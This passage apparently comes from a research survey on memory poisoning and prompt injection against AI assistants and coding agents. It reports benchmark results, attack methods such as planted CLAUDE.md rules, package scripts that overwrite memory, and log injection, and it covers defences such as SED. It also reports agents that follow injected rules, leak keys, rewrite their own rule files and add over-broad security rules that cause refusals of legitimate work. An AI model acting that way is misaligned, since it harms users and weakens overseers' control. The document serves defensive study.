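A stored memory has no effect until the harness retrieves it and the model uses it. The chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish is therefore

P(acted on) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if written and retrieved).

Each rate after the first applies only to the cases that passed the previous stage. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated the full product for a single version of the attack, with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve. Half of the later tasks were related to the false memory and half were not. These are the results for GPT-5.5, converted from their percentages into the number of cases left at each stage:

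| False memory and later task | Attempted | Written | Also retrieved | Also acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or preference, related task | 100 | 100 | 95 | 58 |
| Belief or preference, unrelated task | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent action, related task | 100 | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| Agent action, unrelated task | 100 | 85 | 17 | 2 |

In the last row, the three rates are 85.0%, 20.0% and 11.8%, which multiply to 2.0%. A reader who saw only the writing rate would overestimate the attack's success on an unrelated task by a factor of more than 40. On related tasks, the writing rate is much closer to the overall success rate, because the harness nearly always retrieves the memory and the model usually acts on it.

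According to the paper's abstract, false memories caused the intended actions in 60–89% of evaluations. This range covers only related tasks in which the harness had already retrieved the memory. The overall rate can be much lower because it also depends on how many false memories the model saves. In the full calculation for agent actions on related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 3 of 100 false memories, and the later agent retrieved and acted on all three. This gave it the lowest overall rate of any model, 3%, despite the highest rate of acting on retrieved memories, 100%.

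The retrieval method also affects the result. When the harness put every memory in the context, GPT-5.5 acted on the false one in 11 of 100 unrelated tasks instead of 2. Ranking by similarity offered little protection against false instructions for agents. Even with 40 to 60 stored memories, the false instruction was among the five most similar in at least 98% of unrelated tasks, apparently because instructions about how to work resemble many requests for work. False beliefs and preferences reached the top five in only 3% to 6% of unrelated conversations.

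When models did use a false memory, they usually treated it as helpful background. They treated an invented illness, religious practice or money problem as a constraint on the answer, and an invented liking for a brand led them to recommend it without being asked. The user would still get a sensible answer, which makes the influence hard to notice.

### What happens over many later tasks

The calculation by Pulipaka and colleagues covers one later conversation, but a memory can affect many. *MemoryDojo* tests agents in runs of up to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and team messaging. The attacker alters only one tool result, normally in the first task. The benchmark has 155 runs and compares five memory systems.

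The following results are for GPT-5.6-Luna in the 93 runs that stay within one field. Another model had tuned the attacker's text to each memory system. The first and last columns of figures count runs, and the middle two count later tasks.

| Memory system | Runs: instruction stored | Later tasks: retrieved | Later tasks: acted on | Runs: acted on at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
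| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stored the instruction in every run, yet agents using it acted on the instruction least often. It keeps the original episode but returns short facts about relationships when searched. In the one run the researchers inspected, which used a simpler attack, those facts did not include the instruction. A test that checked only whether the store contained hostile text would have ranked Graphiti as the least safe of the five.

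In a test that was harder for the attacker, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, and the tasks came from all four fields. Most systems stored the instruction about as often as before but retrieved it much less often. With Letta, no agent acted on it. With Memora, agents acted on it in only 5.3% of later tasks, but they did so at least once in 45.2% of runs. A low rate per task can therefore mean that many users are affected at some point.

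### Retention and adoption

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates two outcomes that a single success rate would combine. *Retention* means that a false rule from outside is in the agent's memory after the first session. *Adoption* means that the agent uses the attacker's choice in a later task, after the researchers removed the original text.

In one example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. An imported note contains a rule to use Harbor Clearing instead, and the agent saves the rule. In a new session, the user asks for a routine expense summary, and the agent names Harbor Clearing.

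The benchmark has 288 cases, 192 of which hide the rule in outside content. Wang and colleagues ran each case three times on two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with two models from 2025. The last column below is their count of adoptions divided by the total number of attempts with hidden rules.

| Agent and model | Retained | Adopted, if retained | Retained and adopted, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
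| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Claude Code with GPT-5 retained the most rules and OpenClaw with Gemini the fewest, but both went wrong at the same overall rate. How much an agent remembers is therefore not enough to predict how often it will go wrong.

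The retention rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the task in the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the software could prompt the agent once more if the rule was not in memory afterwards. In separate tests with only one exposure, Claude Code with GPT-5 retained 15% to 60% of the rules, depending on the case. GPT-5 also judged all the results, including its own.

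The most important finding for oversight is that adoption often left no other sign of trouble. Averaged over the four combinations, in 55.7% of the later sessions with a retained rule, the agent finished the work with the attacker's choice in it and showed no loops, contradictions or other odd behaviour. An overseer that looks for failed tasks or erratic agents would miss these cases. To catch the wrong payee, it would have to compare the summary with the expense record, obtained from somewhere other than the agent's memory.

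### Expiry and deletion

False memories fade slowly by themselves. Wang and colleagues ran up to four unrelated Claude Code sessions between the attack and the later task. With GPT-5, Claude Code adopted the attacker's choice in 35% of all cases with no sessions in between and in 30% after four. With Gemini, the share fell from 25% to 20%. In the mixed-field runs of *MemoryDojo*, the instruction had less effect on distant tasks in four of the five memory systems. In Letta, which always keeps a core part of its memory in the context, agents acted on the instruction in about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 sessions.

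A fixed expiry date would cap this, but it would also delete true preferences, which the user would then have to repeat. Neither benchmark tested expiry dates. *MemoryDojo* shows that when an agent acts on a false instruction, the record of that session can create a new memory containing the same instruction. In the runs with tuned attacks, between 37% and 63% of retrievals, depending on the system, involved at least one such later memory. If each memory expired a set time after its own creation, these copies would outlast the original.

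For the same reason, deleting only the original entry may not be enough. A thorough deletion would need a record linking each memory to those it came from. Deleting early would also help, because the agent would have had fewer chances to make copies.

### Filters applied when a memory is written

An overseer could try to filter out false memories before they reach the store. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters with the *MemPoison* benchmark, which is unrelated to the attack of the same name. The benchmark contains 1,227 cases and covers ten models and three kinds of memory.

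They sorted the attacks by how much a filter can see at the moment of writing:

- A direct attack puts the whole false claim into one record, such as a new address for a company's software service.
- A split attack spreads the claim over several records. One might mention that the company has two services, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give its address. Each looks harmless until the agent retrieves them together.
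- A dormant attack stores a rule that applies only in a particular situation, such as the preparation of a month-end report.

The table shows how often the agent produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the models. The last column shows how often the answer was correct without an attack.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | All attacks | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% | 94.4% |
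| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| Language-model judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| Source reliability weighting at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped most direct attacks and reduced accuracy on clean tasks by only 0.7 percentage points. It was much less effective against split attacks, where the harm depends on other records, and dormant attacks, where it depends on a later situation. Gao and colleagues conclude that such filters have a structural blind spot, because they judge each record alone and before anyone uses it. "Blind spot" may be slightly too strong, since the check still prevented more than half of the split and dormant attacks, but an attacker who can choose the method would choose one of those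 two.

Accuracy on clean tasks is also an incomplete measure of a filter's side effects. It would drop if the filter rejected facts needed for the test questions, but not if it rejected other things the user wanted the assistant to remember.

Of these defences, weighting memories by the reliability of their source is the most similar to a source label. It hardly affected direct and dormant attacks but reduced the success of split attacks by two-thirds, probably because the claim fails if one of its pieces is lost. A label seems more useful if it can exclude a record than if it only lowers the record's rank, but it still has to identify the record's real author.

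### Product recommendations planted through links

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products. The businesses spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law.

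The method needs only one click on a website button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes instructions to summarize the page, but also to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. Some prompts contained whole passages of advertising. Free tools let website owners add such buttons without writing the code themselves.

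In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, a well-trained model could at least recognise that the instruction came from a document. Here the instruction arrives as the user's own message, so it has the user's authority. Labelling its source as "user" would be technically correct but would not help, because the company wrote the message that the user sent.

The 50 prompts are evidence only of attempts. Microsoft gives no figures for how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory, or how many recommendations changed. Its story of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The count of 50 comes from links in email, so it leaves out buttons that people found only by browsing.

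Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Finding and deleting a false entry takes little effort when it names an unfamiliar company, but this works less well when the entry resembles a real preference. Clearing everything also removes the memories the user wanted.

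Asking the user to approve each memory before it is saved might work better against this attack than searching the stored memories later, provided that the harness shows the exact sentence it is about to store. A user who clicked a button for a summary would then have reason to wonder why the assistant was asking to remember a supplier.

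## Memory and instruction files in coding agents

A chat assistant's memory mostly holds facts about one person. Coding agents also store instructions about how to work, in ordinary text files that a person, a program or the agent itself can edit. The agent reads several of these files at the start of a session, before the user types anything.

### What the agent reads first

Claude Code uses two kinds of file. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions such as build commands and coding conventions. The model writes *auto memory*, a folder of notes on the user's preferences, corrections and current work, with an index called MEMORY.md. If a project has no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code can instead read AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents use, including OpenAI's Codex. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can also keep separate notes that a model extracts from earlier sessions,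 though this feature is off by default.

| File | Usual author | Who else can change it | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed CLAUDE.md | The organisation's administrators | Normally nobody | The whole file, before all others |
| Project CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The development team | Anyone whose change the team accepts, and the agent | The whole file, up to a size limit |
| Claude Code's MEMORY.md | The model | The user, and programs running under the user's account | The first 200 lines or 25 KB |
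| Codex memories | A model working in the background | The user, and programs running under the user's account | Existing memories, if the user allows it |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Codex. The combined project instructions arrive as a user message, while the sandbox rules and any instructions from a configuration file arrive as developer messages. A safety rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md therefore has the same instruction level as the user's next request, even if an administrator wrote it. Under OpenAI's ranking, a later user request for something the file forbids would formally take precedence.

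A rule can also be in a file without reaching the model. Codex stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. When MEMORY.md grows too long, Claude Code prompts the model to shorten it, so the model decides which entries to merge or drop. The main project CLAUDE.md survives compaction because Claude Code reads it from disk again. According to Anthropic, rules tied to particular folders are lost in the summary until the agent next opens a matching file.

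Suppose the housing charity uses a coding agent to maintain its publishing software. Its AGENTS.md might contain a safety rule (never publish contact details), a preference (use British spelling) and a note that the agent added after a failed test (the upload tool needs an older image format). OpenAI's sample file mixes a preferred package manager with a requirement to ask before adding new production dependencies. Entries in these files are all plain text, so an approved rule looks the same as a guess the agent wrote down.

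### Hostile text in a trusted file

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a memory or instruction file already contains an attacker's text. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes on coding and personal finance, and a small code library. They ran Claude Code on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The user always asked for something ordinary, such as a new search algorithm or advice on everyday spending.

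The attacker had one of three goals:

- For credential theft, an instruction in an automatically loaded file required every new Python file to include code that reads and prints the user's private key. An invented audit served as the justification.
- For an unsafe installation, a note among the coding preferences called for an old version of a software package with known vulnerabilities.
- For brand promotion, a rule in a general behaviour file required every answer about finance to recommend a particular credit card.

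Some tests had one session and others had three, with any changes the agent made to its files carrying over from one session to the next. The first session gave the attack a chance to work, the second contained an unrelated task during which the agent might tidy its memory, and the third tested the same attack again. The table gives the attack success rate for each, and the share of three-session tests in which the text was still in the files at the end. Every figure comes from ten trials.

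| Goal and model | Single session | First of three | Last of three | Text still in files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Credentials, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Credentials, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Credentials, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Installation, Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Installation, Opus 4.7 | 90% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
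| Installation, GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Installation, GPT-5.5 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Brand, Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Brand, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Brand, GPT-5.2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Brand, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures measure the same thing and differ by up to 20 points, so smaller differences elsewhere may be due to chance. Each goal had its own file, so the table can't show whether the goal or the file made an attack succeed.

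Some of the low rates don't show that the models resisted the attack. Haiku and GPT-5.5 mostly skipped the second installation because the package was already there. GPT-5.2 accepted the installation note as legitimate but never ran the command. Haiku's rate on credentials rose from 60% to 100% because it wrote the key-reading code into the project in the first session, then found that code in the last session and apparently took it as normal practice. By then, cleaning the instruction file would have left a second copy of the attack in the code.

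### Refusing an instruction but leaving it in place

Opus never wrote the code that exposed the key, but the instruction to do so was still in the file after all ten three-session tests. It also identified the credit card rule as a probable injection, noting that a finance rule was out of place in a general behaviour file, contradicted a stated policy of brand neutrality, and had the emphatic wording typical of an attack. Opus then ignored the rule and asked the user whether to delete it, but the rule remained in the file in nine of ten tests.

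The experiment's design accounts for part of that figure. The next prompt was scripted and was about something else, so nobody answered the question. A real user might well have said yes, but might also have missed a question at the end of a long answer. When an agent runs overnight, no user is there to answer.

An overseer therefore can't infer from a safe session that the agent's files are safe. An overseer that checked only the code Opus produced would have found nothing wrong. But if the user then switched to Haiku to save money, or Opus gave part of the work to a subagent on a weaker model, the new model would read the same instruction. Haiku followed it in most tests. The overseer would do better to treat a refusal as a warning, quarantine the text and tell a person. An overseer also loses its independence if it takes its own rules from the same file.

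Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences with two different attacks. Opus had the lowest average attack success rate, 18.3%, but both hostile texts remained for the next session in 93.3% of its sequences, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-5.2 had an average attack success rate of 22.5%, and both texts remained in 23.3% of its sequences.

### Agents that edit their own rules

Other models changed the files. Haiku deleted the credit card rule in four of ten tests, explaining that the rule contradicted the user's existing policy. Deletion protects the next session, but an agent that can delete a hostile rule can also delete a genuine one that looks odd. Deleting a rule may also remove the evidence an investigator needs to find out how it got into the file.

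GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 often replaced the credential instruction with their own security rules. These rules were mostly sensible, but an overseer that later read the file could easily mistake them for the owner's policy. In one rule, GPT-5.2 prohibited any "audit" or "telemetry" code that makes outbound network requests, and told future agents to treat a repository instruction requiring such code as compromised. Many legitimate programs report errors over the network, so this rule could make agents refuse reasonable requests long after the attack that prompted it.

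The most worrying edit concerned the installation note. GPT-5.2 did not recognise the note as hostile and copied its requirement into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. Before the edit, the agent would see the requirement only if it opened the preferences file, but afterwards Codex would load it automatically. The edit also changed the wording from a suspiciously insistent instruction to a short remark about which version the tests expect. An overseer that trusts AGENTS.md more than other notes would now give the attacker's requirement more weight, and the agent would appear to have written it.

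These agents had unusually broad permission to edit. The workspace's behaviour file included instructions to save anything useful without asking and to maintain the files that configure the agents' own behaviour. Agents without such instructions might edit less. The examples are also individual cases, and the reason a model gives for an edit may not be the real one.

### What the agent reports to the developer

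An overseer could rely on the agent to report suspicious instructions. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) examines how often agents do this. The memory files in the study described removing defensive checks as good engineering, on the grounds that another part of the program should validate the data, and contained no openly harmful requests. The study tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model. Each completed up to 36 programming tasks with and without the files, and automated tests checked the code for the relevant weakness.

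Claude Code named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out safety checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still crash the program. With OpenCode, the models mostly mentioned the file only in their reasoning. In 18 sessions they called the file an attack in their reasoning, but they named the file in only four of the final messages. Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. Compared with the same task without the file, the code was less secure in three of the 18 sessions and more secure in two.

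The files had no measurable overall effect on security. The share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points. Of 204 pairs of completions, 30 differed in security, and in 15 of those the secure completion was the one written without the file. With one run per task, the study could have missed a modest effect. Even so, general advice to write fewer checks seems much less dangerous than the specific instructions in *Bad Memory*, at least for these models.

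### How the text gets into the file

Gadgil and colleagues placed the text directly in the files. In early trials, they had found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its own trusted files by showing it hostile outside content, but they don't report a success rate for those trials.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, had much more success. They hid a rule in material for a question-answering task and phrased it as a request from the user. On average, Claude Code saved the rule to memory in 66.9% of trials, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in 73.7%. In later sessions, the stored rule caused a leak of private information in 81.7% of trials with Claude Code and 55.5% with OpenClaw. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which may explain much of the difference from the results for the Claude and GPT models. Claude Code saved the rule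 more often from plain text (91.4% of trials) than from PDFs (61.9%) or images (47.5%), perhaps because plain text went directly into the task without a tool call that marked it as outside content.

An attacker can write to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md without the model's cooperation by using a *skill*, an add-on folder of instructions and scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the agent then cannot distinguish the skill's entry from the user's, and that the entry remains after the skill is removed. Ordinary work can also cause problems. In a test described in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a user asked the agent to read a configuration file and save the key findings, and the agent copied passwords into its permanent notes.

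### Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code

In 2026, Cisco showed how a software package could take over Claude Code's memory:

1. The user asks Claude to set up an unfamiliar repository. Claude offers to install the packages it needs, and the user approves.
2. One package runs a script during installation, which is a normal feature of the package manager. The script has the same access to files as the user.
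3. The script overwrites the MEMORY.md file of every project. It also adds a global hook whose output enters the context with each prompt, and changes the user's command-line settings so that auto memory turns itself back on.
4. In later sessions, even after a restart, Claude reads the attacker's text as established project policy.

Claude Code then loaded the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md into the system prompt. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret key, it recommended a source file that would be shared with other developers, advised against the usual safe methods and gave no warning. The researchers reported one demonstration and no success rate, but the script wrote to the files directly, so no model had to be persuaded to save anything.

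Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also said that it treats the user's account on the machine, and any scripts that run under it, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

The change lowers the formal authority of a poisoned memory, but a script can still edit the notes and settings of the account it runs under. User-level authority is enough for many attacks, because a user may legitimately ask for a particular package or recommend a product. The attacks in *Bad Memory* that worked through Codex's AGENTS.md had only user-level authority. Anthropic's view of responsibility is common in computer security, but it fits awkwardly here because the agent proposed the installation and the user only approved it.

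### OpenClaw's logs and channel names

Text can also gain authority because a programmer puts it in the wrong part of the context. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 concerned the agent's context. Four of these described ordinary data that could enter the context and be mistaken for instructions: Slack channel descriptions, headers in an error log, link names, and file paths.

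The Slack case was the clearest example of text being given the wrong instruction level. OpenClaw could include a channel's topic or description in the system prompt, so anyone allowed to edit that text could write at the highest instruction level. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw as low severity (3.7 out of 10). It affected only installations connected to Slack, and an attacker still had to get the model to act on the text.

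The security company Eye Security describes a similar problem with logs in *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026). When a connection to OpenClaw failed early, the software recorded details that the connecting program had supplied about itself. An outsider who could reach the system could insert almost 14,800 characters this way without logging in. The text had no effect until someone asked the agent to read its logs and find a fault. When Eye Security tried this, the agent noticed the planted text and warned about it. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the flaw.

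Suwansathit and colleagues trace all four cases to the assumption that these routes carried only information, never instructions. The log case matters particularly for oversight, because overseers read logs to find out what happened. If the overseer is a language model, text logged from a stranger's failed connection can enter its context too.

### Protecting the files

Making rule files read-only for the agent would have prevented GPT-5.2 from moving the installation note into AGENTS.md. This works best if a different account owns the file, since a script like Cisco's can usually undo restrictions the user has set. Claude Code's managed CLAUDE.md comes close to this. Administrators install it in a system folder, and developers cannot exclude it individually, but a session started with all CLAUDE.md loading turned off skips it too. If rule files are read-only, the agent can no longer correct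 outdated rules. Bad rules are also protected, and the model can still ignore what it reads. The charity's ban on publishing contact details should therefore be enforced by a permission setting or a hook, with the line in AGENTS.md only as an explanation.

Keeping rules and facts in separate files makes it possible to protect the rules while the agent keeps taking notes. Both companies already do this to some extent. OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md and to treat memories as a helpful extra. Codex also has a setting that excludes sessions with web searches or external tools from memory. This closes one route into memory, but anything useful in those sessions is lost too. Gadgil and colleagues go further, proposing that low-trust files supply facts but never override safety rules.

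In their own tests, the unsafe package was listed in a file of coding preferences, and three of the four models installed it in at least 80% of single sessions. A required version number is both a fact about the project and an instruction to install something, so putting it in a separate file does not by itself stop the model from acting on it. The separation probably helps most by giving people a short file to review.

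Review suits rule files because they rarely change. Gadgil and colleagues want explicit approval for every change to the most influential files, and Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to review them as carefully as code. A reviewer would probably reject the instruction to print a private key. The advice to leave validation to another component is harder to catch, because it resembles an engineering opinion and doesn't use words such as "security" or "attack". Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's instruction file imports text from outside the working folder. It asks only once per project, so someone could apparently change the imported text later without triggering a new request.

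Version history helps after a mistake has entered an instruction file. Teams usually keep the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md under version control, which records each change and the account that made it, and lets them restore an earlier copy. An overseer could compare the file with the last approved version before each session to notice a deletion, a new security rule or a moved instruction, regardless of what the agent reported. The account name is weaker evidence of who made a change, since an agent often works under its user's name.

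Claude Code stores its auto memory outside the project folder, so the project's version history normally does not include it. Claude Code can record when the model last wrote a note, but the timestamp does not show which document or conversation the note came from. The files the agent changes most often therefore have the poorest record of where their contents came from, unless the user sets up a separate history for them.

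## A defence that learns security rules and adds them to the system prompt

In the tests by Gadgil and colleagues, some coding agents replaced a hostile instruction with security rules of their own. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence built on such rules. The system, SED, turns successful attacks on an agent into written rules and adds the relevant ones to the agent's system prompt. Attacks succeed far less often as a result. However, a rule drawn from one attack can be too broad, and an attacker can deliberately cause SED to write such a rule.

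### How an attack becomes a rule

SED leaves the working agent's model unchanged and alters only what the model reads:

1. A user's request arrives. A *retriever* finds the stored rules that match it best and adds them to the system prompt. At first the store is empty.
2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A *judge*, which is a language model, reads the finished *trajectory*, meaning the request, the agent's actions and the tools' output. If it finds no harm, SED stores nothing.
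4. If it finds harm, it describes what went wrong and picks out the evidence. A *synthesizer*, also a language model, turns this record into at most three rules.
5. An *organizer* files each rule in a tree, with general rules above specific ones.

A rule has six fields, *p* = (*n*, *d*, *σ*, *D*, *R*, *h*). The table paraphrases a rule that SED learned from a case in which a user got an agent to play an unrestricted version of itself.

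| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name, *n* | Jailbreak through "developer mode" role-play |
| Description, *d* | Stops the assistant from obeying requests that use a fictional mode to override its guidelines |
| Scope, *σ* | Requests to ignore the guidelines, adopt such a mode and produce content the assistant would normally refuse |
| Detection conditions, *D* | The user describes a persona without restrictions, tells the assistant to disregard its guidelines, and asks for harmful content |
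| Responses, *R* | Refuse the role-play and the harmful content, but help with any harmless task inside the request |
| Harm note, *h* | The agent accepted the role-play and wrote disinformation about an election |

To file a new rule, the organizer compares the rule's name with the names already in the tree. If none is similar enough, the rule starts a new branch. Otherwise, a language model merges the rule with an existing one, places it above one that it covers, adds it separately, or groups it with related rules. When the model groups rules, it can also rewrite their shared parent to cover them all.

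The retriever uses the cosine similarity described earlier for stored examples. It compares the user's request *x* with the body of each rule *p*, using an embedding model φ:

*s*(*x*, *p*) = cos(φ(*x*), φ(body(*p*)))

The defence works down the ranking until it has three rules, taking no more than two from the same family. It then adds each rule's nearest parent, so the agent reads at most six rules.

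The rules appear under a heading that marks them as mandatory, at the highest of the three instruction levels. An introductory instruction limits each rule to requests that fall within its scope and actually involve the harmful content. The write path is unusual because it can start with an attacker's message in a tool result and end in the system prompt, passing through only the judge, the synthesizer and the organizer.

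Despite their high level, the rules are still advisory text. In one failed case, the agent declined to write an attack on a database and then supplied a working example. On one benchmark, Le and colleagues also gave every defence a gate that could block tool calls.

### What the rules achieved

On AgentDojo, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, SED lowered the attack success rate from 49.0% to 0.42%. The best of four other defences lowered it to 3.7%. The agent completed 89.7% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, with or without SED. When the agent was attacked, SED raised its completion rate from 44.4% to 87.9%, because the agent kept working on the user's task instead of the attacker's.

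The AgentDojo figure may not fully carry over to real use. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that the released code for this test uses AgentDojo's own security checker to decide which episodes to store, although Le and colleagues write that their judge never sees the benchmark's labels. If the published result came from the released code, it shows how SED performs with a checker that never mistakes a harmless episode for an attack or the reverse, and no such checker exists outside a benchmark.

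Le and colleagues used three other tests to measure how much each part of the memory contributed. In two of them, a program keeps rewriting a harmful request in response to the agent's answers. The third, RedCode, measures whether an agent produces or runs risky code. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above.

| Memory | AutoDAN-Turbo attacks | X-Teaming attacks | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
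| None | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Records of past attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Rules written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Rules organised in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Much of SED's benefit seems to come from showing the agent records of past attacks, which accounts for at least 69% of the total reduction in each column. Writing rules and organising them helps further.

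SED cannot stop the first attack of a new kind, because it learns only after the agent has done harm. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded with 98 against the unprotected agent and with 10 against SED. Most of those 10 came early in the run, while the store was still empty.

The agent and the judge used the same base model in separate calls, so the judge may miss harm for the same reasons that the agent caused it. Le and colleagues didn't test a different judge, but they compared SED with GuardAgent, which used the same model to check each action against a fixed specification. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 87.8% of the time against GuardAgent, and X-Teaming 47.4%, so using a model as a judge does not by itself explain SED's results.

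### The cost to harmless tasks

To measure side effects, Le and colleagues let SED learn from harmful requests, froze the rules, and gave them to an agent doing harmless tasks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with harmless counterparts, SED wrote 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes. With these rules, the agent's score on the harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusal rate rose from 0% to 5.1%. On WildJailbreak, a set of chat requests, the agent answered 96.0% of harmless prompts with 40 rules, down from 97.6% without them.

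Some of SED's drawbacks don't show up as refusals. In one example, a user asked an agent to handle whatever requests it found in an inbox. One email asked for routine updates to two sales records. Another, from an attacker, also asked the agent to delete two other records, worth a total of $223,000. Without SED, the agent deleted them. With SED, it deleted nothing, but it asked the user to confirm every action, including the routine updates. This is a minor inconvenience when the user is at the keyboard, but an agent working overnight would have stopped there.

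How much these defences reduce the completion of harmless tasks also depends heavily on the setting. *SafeHarbor* (2026) describes another system that stores safety rules and retrieves them, designed specifically to limit over-refusal. When Le and colleagues ran it on customer-relations tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, completion of harmless tasks fell from 87.1% to 39.4%, compared with 86.6% under SED.

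A rule can also block one kind of request completely and barely change the average. If those requests make up 2% of the test, the average falls by only two points, even though users who need help with them get none.

### One injection and one over-broad rule

Noor and Jiang tried to cause this kind of damage. They used AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where an agent reads messages, invites users and adds people to channels. They hid an instruction in content that the agent would read. The agent, based on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, followed it and added an outsider to a private channel. SED's judge correctly marked the trajectory as harmful, and the synthesizer wrote a rule.

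The right lesson would have been to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but the synthesizer could instead write a rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe. Such a rule stops the attack, but it also prevents the agent from adding a new colleague when a manager asks.

Noor and Jiang compared two versions of SED, one that had learned from an ordinary injection and one that had also learned from a single membership attack. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks, repeating the whole experiment ten times. The agent completed all 50 tasks with the first version and 18 of 50 with the second. With the second version, it refused at least one legitimate request in every repetition.

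The damage was limited to that one area, and the agent still completed all the unrelated Slack tasks. SED's retrieval method probably explains this. It matches rules to the user's request, so a rule about membership enters the system prompt mainly when somebody asks for a membership change, including the legitimate changes that the rule can wrongly block.

SED still stopped the original injection, which failed in all 60 attempts after succeeding in all six against an agent with no rules.

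The size of the effect is uncertain. The agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks in a second set of ten repetitions, compared with 36% in the first, but the difference could be due to chance. Further attacks of the same kind did not broaden the rule. When the agent then did ordinary work with SED still running, success on legitimate tasks recovered to roughly 60–65%. However, the rule stayed in the store, and requests to add several people at once remained a problem.

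The housing charity could suffer the same way. Suppose a hidden line in a tenant's letter causes the agent to publish phone numbers once, and SED responds by adding a rule to the system prompt that publishing tenants' complaints is unsafe. The charity would remove the numbers within the hour, but the agent might refuse to publish any later report. Someone who wanted to suppress the complaints would benefit far more from the rule than from the leak.

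### Why some agents were unaffected

Each step in this attack depends on the one before it:

successful injection → harmful trajectory → new rule → over-broad rule → refusal of legitimate requests.

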